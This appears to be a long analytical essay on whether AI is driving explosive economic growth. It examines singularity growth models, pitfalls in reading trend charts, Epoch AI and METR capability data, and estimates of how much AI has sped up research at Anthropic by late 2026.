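Output can never exceed ten times its starting value, even if machine work becomes free. The economy grows very fast for several years and then almost stops growing, while nearly all income is paid for the tasks that only people can do.

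Automating more tasks raises the limit. If machines learned half of the remaining tasks and the same people did the rest, the limit would rise from 10 to 40. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines learn new kinds of work, and cheaper computation would help only as far as it speeds up that learning. A tenfold rise in output would still be one of the largest changes in economic history, so the bottleneck argument is stronger against a singularity than against a decade of explosive growth.

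### Nordhaus's tests

The model in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021) assumes that cheap capital easily replaces labor. According to Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, a typical simulation has a constant labor force, technology that makes capital 10% more effective each year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between labor and information capital. In this simulation, capital slowly takes a larger share of income, and economic growth accelerates although the pace of innovation stays the same. Economic statistics should show whether cheap capital does replace labor easily.

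By the end of the process, labor hardly matters and output is proportional to capital. If each unit of capital then produces 10% more every year and investors save a constant share of output, the growth rate would also rise by 10% a year, going from 5% to 50% in about 24 years. Output would grow doubly exponentially, but it would not become infinite at any finite date.

Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity from such a model and looked for them mainly in US data. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarizes the results.

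| What should happen | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Rising by about 0.5% a year, so roughly a century away |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Prices outside computing were falling slowly |
| Capital grows faster than output | It was falling slowly relative to output |
| Information capital dominates the capital stock | Rising, but more than a century away |
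| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near". His evidence is good against the claim that growth had already begun to accelerate, but it is weaker as a forecast, because his tests extend slow trends for a century although his own model predicts that such trends will speed up. One commenter on the forum post also objected that the data cover a short period and that the model makes strong assumptions. The wage test shows why the assumptions matter. Wages soar in Nordhaus's model because labor stays scarce and useful, whereas in Hanson's they collapse once machines can do every job. Slow wage growth is therefore evidence against the kind of explosion Nordhaus modeled, but not the kind Hanson did.

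The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators. Five measure three of the tests from the 2021 version, and the other seven, such as interest rates and electricity generation, are new. The researchers dropped the ratio of capital to output because they think it could move either way. It would rise at first but might then fall once each machine produced much more. In July 2026 the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

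| Rating, July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of total factor productivity and of labor productivity; primary energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

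The researchers estimate each indicator's trend up to 2019, hold it flat at its 2010 level, and simulate random variation around that level. They call the evidence "strong" if the latest value exceeds 95% of the simulations, and "mild" if it exceeds 80%. An indicator that only kept rising at its old pace can therefore be rated strong, and the lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing an earlier upward trend. If all twelve indicators only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, two or three would rate mild or better by chance. Six did, so the economy has shifted toward capital and software, but output and productivity have not accelerated.

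### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Explosive growth usually means world output rising by 30% or more a year, about ten times the present rate. Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of reaching that rate by 2043. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a century of technological progress within a decade, which could happen without output keeping pace.

Some economists use companies' spending to infer how large a productivity boom to expect from AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, notes that the five largest US technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment. It estimates that a boom would have to multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7 to justify the investment projected through 2027. If that sector made up 2% of the economy, one such boom would give total output a one-time increase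 of only a few percent. Explosive growth would need a series of booms or a much larger AI sector. The method measures investors' beliefs, and investors in earlier technologies have often been wrong.

The dispute about current statistics concerns much smaller numbers. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, February 2026) reported the view that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. On this theory, a new technology first lowers measured productivity while companies reorganize around it, then raises it later.

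The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average of 2%. It also cited an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centers and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of US growth in the first half of that year. Building data centers adds to output even if nobody uses them productively.

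Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* found that total factor productivity, the part of growth that added labor and capital do not explain, rose by 0.07% over the same year, after correcting for how hard companies worked their staff and equipment. This is strong evidence against a broad jump in efficiency, but weaker evidence against Hanson's kind of growth, which comes largely from adding machines, because total factor productivity excludes the growth that added machines produce.

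Neither 1.9% nor 2.5% is close to explosive, but the sceptics who cite such figures mostly dispute that a boom has begun and don't give a date by which one would have to appear. Hanson's formula can be used to estimate the point at which machine workers would visibly affect growth. If machines whose price halves every two years took over a tenth of labor's weight, growth would rise from 4.3 to 6.4 log points a year. The Stanford indicators show no such rise, so machine workers had probably not reached that point by mid-2026.

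Machines could spread from there to most jobs quickly. In a version of the model with many kinds of job, Hanson assumed that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. Machines could then go from a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years, if output per person grew by 22% a year over that period. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore compatible with either an explosion in the 2040s or no explosion.

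## Why steady growth can look like a speed-up

World output was still growing at an ordinary pace in 2026, but many AI charts seemed to shoot upward. Some show a real rise in the growth rate. Others would look much the same if AI had improved by a constant percentage every year, because the apparent speed-up comes from the axis, the test or the choice of events to count.

### The knee in the curve

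On a linear axis, every exponential seems to stay flat for a long time and then turn sharply upward. Popular accounts call this turn the "knee", and Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that many technologies, including Moore's law, were approaching theirs. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, objects that exponentials have no knee and that the apparent one moves whenever the vertical scale changes.

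Take a component count that starts at 1,000 and doubles every two years. On a linear chart that ends in year 20, the curve passes a tenth of the chart's height around year 13 and then seems to take off. If the chart runs to year 40, the curve still looks flat at year 13 and seems to take off around year 33. On a logarithmic axis, both charts show a straight line.

Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, believes that growth always follows an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and flattens toward a ceiling. The S-curve and the exponential differ by 15% once the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling. Modis took roughly this point as the real knee, which would leave only a 7-fold to 14-fold rise after it. But nobody can locate the point without knowing the ceiling. Modis expected the number of transistors per chip to rise less than eightfold after 2012. On a different measure, the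 performance per dollar of Nvidia's data-center GPUs rose about 37-fold between 2016 and 2025.

### Thresholds and late adoption

A system that improves steadily can still become useful suddenly. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, one mistake ruins it, and a machine's error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Errors per step | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
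| 2 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 36% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 60% |

A customer who needs the machine to succeed at least a third of the time would ignore it for two years and buy it in year three, even though its error rate fell by the same percentage each year.

Software security may have crossed such a threshold in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. This spike could have occurred because models improved steadily until one was good enough, or because one model was an unusually large step forward. We can't tell which from the number of disclosures.

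Adoption of a new product can speed up even if the product never changes. The rate often depends on both how many people already use it and how many don't yet, so uptake starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI trends, shows that hardly any US job postings mentioned AI agents before 2024, while roughly 48,000 did in 2025. Adoption rates for agents were still in single digits in most business functions. The boom in postings shows that employers had become interested in agents, but it isn't evidence that agents were improving faster than before.

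Growth in a total can also speed up while each part grows steadily, as when machines join a slower-growing body of human researchers. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total's growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it made up most of the total. By the third quarter of 2026, its quarterly growth had slowed to 47%, or less than 5-fold a year.

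### Tests scored from 0 to 100%

Percentage scores compress progress at both ends of the scale. Converting them to odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, is a convenient way to undo this. Suppose a model starts at 0.8% and its odds double every two months. It scores 11% after eight months, rises to 89% over the next twelve, and reaches 99% eight months later. Anyone who followed only the percentage would see a long failure, a sudden breakthrough and a slowdown.

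ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. According to Globaia, the best score on it rose from 18% to 98.5%. The odds of a correct answer therefore rose about 300-fold, or a little over eight doublings. Those doublings may have come at a constant pace or ever faster, and two scores aren't enough to determine which. The curve looks dramatic largely because of the percentage scale. With so few wrong answers left, the test can't measure later progress, so the flat line after that isn't evidence of a slowdown.

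How quickly models pass a test also depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. If all the questions are about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them. At the same rate of improvement, models take longer to pass a test whose questions range widely in difficulty.

### Milestones that crowd toward the present

Kurzweil's price-performance chart plots measured speeds and prices, but he also relied on a chart of historical milestones, which depends on someone's judgment about which events mattered.

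One such chart in his book uses data from Modis, who gathered 302 events from about fifteen lists and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the big bang to the internet. Modis admits that the data are weak. One list came without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

The calculation has a more basic problem. Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and he assumed that all 28 were about equally important:

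change = importance / time until the next milestone

A milestone therefore counts as twice as much change if the next one follows in half the time. The curve of "change" rises steeply, but it is based only on the gaps between dates, not on any measurement of change itself.

When Modis fitted an exponential to this curve, the change per milestone roughly doubled each time, so the gaps between milestones roughly halved. Infinitely many milestones then fit into a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's argument about ever faster researchers. The fit predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change by about 2023. Modis preferred an S-curve, which predicted the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078. The exponential forecast has clearly failed, but that does not mean the S-curve is right.

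The crowding may also be an illusion of memory. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber described how the gaps between notable events over 40,000 years seemed to shrink toward zero within the next few decades, then asked whether this was only a by-product of how people remember the past. In *2006* (2007), where his list of events converges around 2040, he suggested that people and history books may give equal space to ever longer stretches of time as they go back. If an author gives one chapter to the last 20 years, one to the 40 years before that and one to the preceding 80, history will seem to speed up toward the author's own day. Hutter credits Schmidhuber when warning that Kurzweil's plots may reflect which data Kurzweil selected.

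Modis thought that fading memory could by itself explain the pattern in his data. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would think so in a thousand years. He later partly answered this concern in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The analysis there includes only the very greatest events of the last 700,000 years, which are unlikely to be forgotten. Its forecasts also depend mainly on the six most recent milestones, most of which people recognized immediately, such as the internet and AI.

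This answers the worry about forgotten events better than the worry about overrated recent ones, since people can recognize an event's importance immediately and still overestimate it. A fairer check would compare lists that people drew up in different centuries. Lists from 1900 and 2000 should point to the same date if history is converging on one, but the later list should point to a later date if memory causes the pattern.

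### One improvement on several scales

Even careful measurements can show either steady or accelerating growth, depending on the scale. The chess ratings that Felten cited rose in nearly a straight line, but every gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A program that gained 40 points a year would therefore multiply its odds of beating an opponent that never improved by ten every decade.

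| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program gains Elo points at a steady rate, so its odds of winning grow exponentially, while its expected score eventually almost stops rising. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, adds that Elo points have a clear meaning as chances of winning, but not as amounts of ability outside such contests.

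A poor choice of scale can even produce a mathematical singularity. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works between failures, a standard measure in engineering. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails once in 10 tasks on average. If its accuracy then rises by one percentage point a month, it fails once in 20 tasks after five months and once in 100 after nine. After ten months it stops failing, and the time between failures becomes infinite. The time between failures exactly follows dx/dt = k·x^p with p = 2, although accuracy has only risen from 90% to 100%.

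Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the hole's outer boundary. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates he had used. The infinity in the time between failures would remain on a logarithmic scale, and disappears only on a scale with a maximum, such as accuracy.

### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

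AI models soon get nearly everything right on any single benchmark, so no one benchmark can be used to track their progress for long. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index therefore combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, much as Elo ratings compare players who have never played each other. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

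A given gain in points multiplies the odds of success on a given test by roughly the same factor anywhere on the scale. The index therefore already works like a logarithm, so a straight line on it is equivalent to exponential growth.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. The scores listed in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* rose unevenly.

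| Period | Best model at the start and end | Scores | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 – March 2023 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 118.6, 125.8 | 7 |
| March 2023 – April 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | 125.8, 127.3 | 1 |
| April – December 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, o1 | 127.3, 142.3 | 22 |
| December 2024 – November 2025 | o1, Gemini 3 Pro | 142.3, 154.0 | 13 |

The early rows are uncertain (the interval for GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133), but the table looks more like a jump in 2024 followed by a steady climb than a rate that kept rising. Epoch AI later scored GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167, a gain of about 16 points a year since GPT-5.

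In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Globaia. That score raises the average gain since GPT-5 to about 19 points a year. Globaia leaves open whether this was a single jump or the start of a steeper climb. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models or tests, which can shift older scores by a few points and could explain part of the gap between 167 and 174. The index shows one change of slope up to September 2026, and it is too early to say whether a second has begun.

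Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more formally by fitting eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, a line with a break and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability. Each curve was fitted only to earlier data, then judged on how well it predicted the next six months. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, so the study can't rule out a continuing acceleration.

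A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which came from a benchmark called WeirdML. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to write working code, without outside tools, and developers had not concentrated on such tasks. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend might not show up.

Epoch AI attributes the faster slope to developers turning to reasoning models and relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. The three measures that sped up consist largely of these subjects, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. Larger budgets and better algorithms may also have contributed to the faster slope.

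The timing fits this explanation only loosely. The index's slope changed in April 2024, but OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* finds a similar mismatch in METR's data, where the faster trend starts around February or March 2024 and includes several models that don't reason step by step. The post also rejects training on human feedback as the cause, because OpenAI had used that method since 2022. But a method that looks for a single break will place it somewhere even if progress sped up gradually, a limitation Ho and colleagues acknowledge in their own work.

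### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. According to Globaia, it grew from two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. The doubling time depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at about 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

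A single change of slope would produce these shrinking numbers even if growth did not keep speeding up, because each later starting date leaves out more of the slow years. Data up to April 2026 give a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, almost the same as in January. The comparison is not exact, because METR had meanwhile corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Epoch AI also finds one break in this series, with a 40% faster trend from October 2024, several months later than the date in the forum post. The most likely explanation is one lasting change of slope at some point in 2024.

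The agreement between the two measures is weaker support than it seems. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that benchmark makers and model developers influence each other, so a shared flaw in measurement could have produced both breaks.

A slower or faster trend since the spring of 2026 would be hard to detect until METR adds longer tasks. The longest tasks in its collection take a person about 16 hours, and METR considers estimates above that length unreliable.

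The time horizon also resembles the time between failures. If a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of work, doubling its horizon means halving its failure rate. The horizon therefore grows exponentially if the failure rate falls by a steady percentage each year. If the rate fell by the same absolute amount each year, the horizon would follow a hyperbola and become infinite when the rate reached zero. Ord notes that an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task that METR tests. The model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another model might solve much harder problems. Even a clear acceleration in the time horizon could therefore be partly an effect of the scale.

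### A second change of slope at Anthropic

The best evidence for a more recent acceleration comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used scores for models Anthropic had not released. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, its models improved by about 15 points per year before October 2025 and by about 29 points per year since. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the ratio of the two rates as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the increase to AI assistance in research.

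In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as a single step up at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it, but argues that the unreleased models rule out that reading.

The ratio also depends on the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The 1.4 figure may be more accurate if Anthropic had fallen behind in 2025 and was catching up, because a company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier. But if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's cautions that the index favors tasks that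 are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like a speed-up.

### A test for acceleration

Readers can test a claim of acceleration themselves. The first step is to keep the tasks, the version of the index and the group of models the same throughout. For example, adding unreleased models only to the recent part of a series could by itself make steady growth look like a speed-up.

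The next step is to plot the logarithm of the measure. Elo ratings and the capabilities index already behave like logarithms, so they need no conversion. For a percentage score, the quantity to plot is the logarithm of the odds.

The next step is to check whether the slope keeps rising, which takes at least three successive periods because two slopes can show only one change. Doubling times of 12, 12, 6 and 6 months mean that growth sped up once, whereas 12, 8, 5 and 3 months mean that it kept speeding up. Each period also has to be long enough that an ordinary gap between two model releases doesn't determine the result.

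So far there are two slopes for Anthropic's models, 15 and 29 points a year. According to Globaia, writers at the publication Scheme think a one-time jump fits these data as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. Data from the year starting in October 2026 will give a third slope. If it is again close to 29, the growth rate rose once and then held. METR's interval for the second slope extends up to 42, so the third would have to be well above 42 to be strong evidence that the rate is still rising.

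## How much AI speeds up its own development so far

By the autumn of 2026, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic and had probably sped up the improvement of the company's models by more than half. That estimate covers one company and rests largely on evidence that is not public. AI has not yet visibly affected the trend in chip hardware. Published figures for AI's contribution range from a 19% slowdown to a 12-fold gain, mainly because they measure different things.

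### From code written to progress made

Uplift is how many times faster a piece of work goes with AI help. People discussing uplift often confuse four quantities: the share of code that AI writes, the uplift on a single task, the uplift to a whole research program, and AI's effect on how fast models improve.

Suppose that researchers at a company spend half their time writing code, a fifth reviewing it, and the rest deciding what to try and interpreting results. AI now writes 90% of the code and makes that half of the work ten times as fast. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 5 + 20 + 30 = 55 hours, so each researcher gets 1.8 times as much done. Even if writing code took no time, each researcher would get only twice as much done.

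Researchers also need computers for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. Economists commonly assume that an input's weight equals its share of the cost, so research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1.22, the cube root of 1.8. Better algorithms supply only 1.43 of the 3.82 yearly doublings of effective compute. If they arrive 22% faster and nothing else changes, the total rises to 4.13 doublings a year.

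| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 90% |
| Uplift on coding | 10 |
| Uplift to a researcher's whole job | 1.8 |
| Uplift to the research program | 1.22 |
| Effect on the rate of progress | 1.08 |

The calculation of uplift doesn't include the share of code that AI writes. AI could write every line without speeding up the work if people took as long to specify and correct its code as they once took to write their own.

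Producing more code can also create more work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more. If reviewing took twice as long in the example, the 55 hours would become 75 and the researcher's gain would fall from 1.8 to 1.33. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

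### Evidence on code and single tasks

In the best-designed study, programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers for 246 real tasks on open-source software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%.

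The programmers needed little help and used the tools of early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about later models. The gap between the programmers' own estimates and METR's measurements matters more, because most later figures are self-reports.

METR began a larger follow-up that August. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. By then many participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably removed the tasks on which AI helped most and made the measured gain too small.

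Self-reported gains have risen quickly since. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported a 1.4-fold to 2-fold gain, and a survey at Anthropic in which staff using Claude Mythos Preview reported a gain of about 4-fold. By October 2026, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The 12-fold figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls.

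METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had shown that people judge such gains badly. The rise from 4-fold to 12-fold is still informative if people overestimate by a similar factor each time, but the levels are not reliable.

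Claude wrote more than four fifths of the code Anthropic published in May 2026, compared with a "low single-digits" percentage before February 2025, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. The number of lines each engineer merged per day rose about 8-fold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. These figures can overstate how much AI speeds up development, because AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and easier coding encourages people to write programs they would once have skipped.

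The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Anthropic had shown only faster coding "entirely under human control" (Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*). That is a fair description of the code figures, but Anthropic also compared Claude with its researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Mythos Preview did better than the human 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

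AI does best on work that a computer can score. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small language model. It reports an average speedup of about 16-fold for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and 34-fold for Opus 4.6 in early 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for such optimization problems, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. Engineers have already removed most of the waste from frontier training, so a 34-fold speedup on a small, inefficient program doesn't mean that anyone can train a frontier model 34 times as fast.

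### What the companies report about whole projects

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. Both the claim and the measurements behind it come from OpenAI.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses those measurements to argue that AI is far from doing research alone. He points out that OpenAI's models finished only 86% of the research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes without human help. Their success rate fell to 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were no better than the average for the first seven months of the year. On METR's benchmark tasks, Mythos Preview reached 80% at a task length of three hours. Naam extrapolates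 from the capabilities index that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would reach 80% on METR's tasks at about four hours, 16 times the task length at which OpenAI's models reached 80% on its real research.

He grants that the two sets of tasks differ. His comparison is strong evidence that AI could not yet run a research program by itself, since a long project involves hundreds of such tasks. It is much weaker evidence about uplift, because a model that needs one correction in a two-day job counts as having needed help, even though it may have saved the researcher most of the two days.

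Anthropic's R&D Automation Index shows a similar pattern. The company rates Claude's role in each piece of research work, and by its ratings Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Naam adds that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done.

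| Figure | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Time on tasks, early 2025 | 19% longer with AI | METR's randomized trial |
| Time on tasks, follow-up | 4% to 18% shorter, perhaps no change | METR's second experiment |
| Productivity of technical workers, 2026 | 1.4-fold to 2-fold | self-reports to METR |
| Productivity at Anthropic, April 2026 | about 4-fold | company's own survey |
| Productivity at Anthropic, October 2026 | about 12-fold | staff self-reports, cited by METR |
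| Code written by Claude, May 2026 | over 80% | company's own figure |
| Research work led by Claude, August 2026 | 26% | company's own figure |
| Task length at 80% success without help | about 15 minutes | OpenAI's own data, read by Naam |

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy treats "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" as a threshold, and the company has used a doubling of the normal pace to judge whether it has reached it. In August 2026 its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company still considered a true value above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of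 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic soon shifted its position, saying in an amended share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*).

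METR's fuller assessment followed in November. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying benchmark scores, training compute, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the rise from 15 to 29 index points a year. According to Lorica, they guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

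If AI supplied 80% of the 14 extra points, Anthropic's models would have improved by about 18 points a year without it, so AI multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.6. METR's estimates are uncertain enough that the true multiple could be above or below 2. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

Employees may well exaggerate when they report 12-fold productivity, but their figure does not contradict METR's effect of 1.6. In the worked example, researchers who did 12 times as much would speed up research 2.3-fold, and effective compute would then grow 1.5 times as fast as before.

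Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show others how to go faster. He also said that he shared many of METR's conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

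Some researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were sceptical, according to Hyperdimensional, whose author also works at OpenAI. They criticized the lack of public evidence and suggested that Anthropic's progress came from its growing spending on compute. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this objection, because more compute for experiments could also speed up research without help from AI.

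Estimates of the speed-up have risen. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic's published estimates that autumn were at least 1.5 and then about 1.7, and METR later estimated the total acceleration at 1.9. Part of the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models to the data, so the rising estimates do not show how much the speed-up itself grew.

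### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can raise the rate of progress without starting a process that keeps raising it. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would continue to accelerate if the human workforce and the stock of compute stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three numbers, and the product has to exceed 1:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

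Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research, the returns ratio λ/β, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They find that the capabilities index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. To sustain the acceleration, each additional index point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's whole research effort 15% more productive.

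The actual response is the least certain of the three numbers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear gain. If the staff's later report of a 4-fold gain were accurate, each point would have added about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think 4-fold is very likely an overestimate, and labor is only one input to research, so the true response is probably below 9%, though they expect it to be rising. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

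The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and the paper cites several estimates of that rate. The table assumes throughout that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns ratio | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their assumption) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

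Under the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, but going from 9% to 15% per point would make it less than twice as strong. The 4-fold estimate of the productivity gain could explain much of the difference. If the true gain over those 16 points was between 1.4-fold and 2-fold, as in METR's survey of technical workers, each point brought only 2% to 4%, and the loop would need to be roughly four to seven times as strong.

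The newest self-reports do not close the gap either. Reported productivity at Anthropic tripled between April and October 2026. At 29 points a year, its models gained about 14 or 15 points over those months, so productivity rose about 8% per point, compounded. If the staff are right, productivity rose quickly because the models improved quickly, and each point raised it about as much as before.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the response. Earlier research implies that a one-point rise in the index is equivalent to 15% to 30% more compute for running AI researchers. This gain counts only in proportion to the share of the research budget spent on running them. Even if each point is equivalent to 30% more compute, that share would have to exceed one half before the loop could sustain itself. No company publishes the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is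 probably still low compared with the shares spent on pay and experiments.

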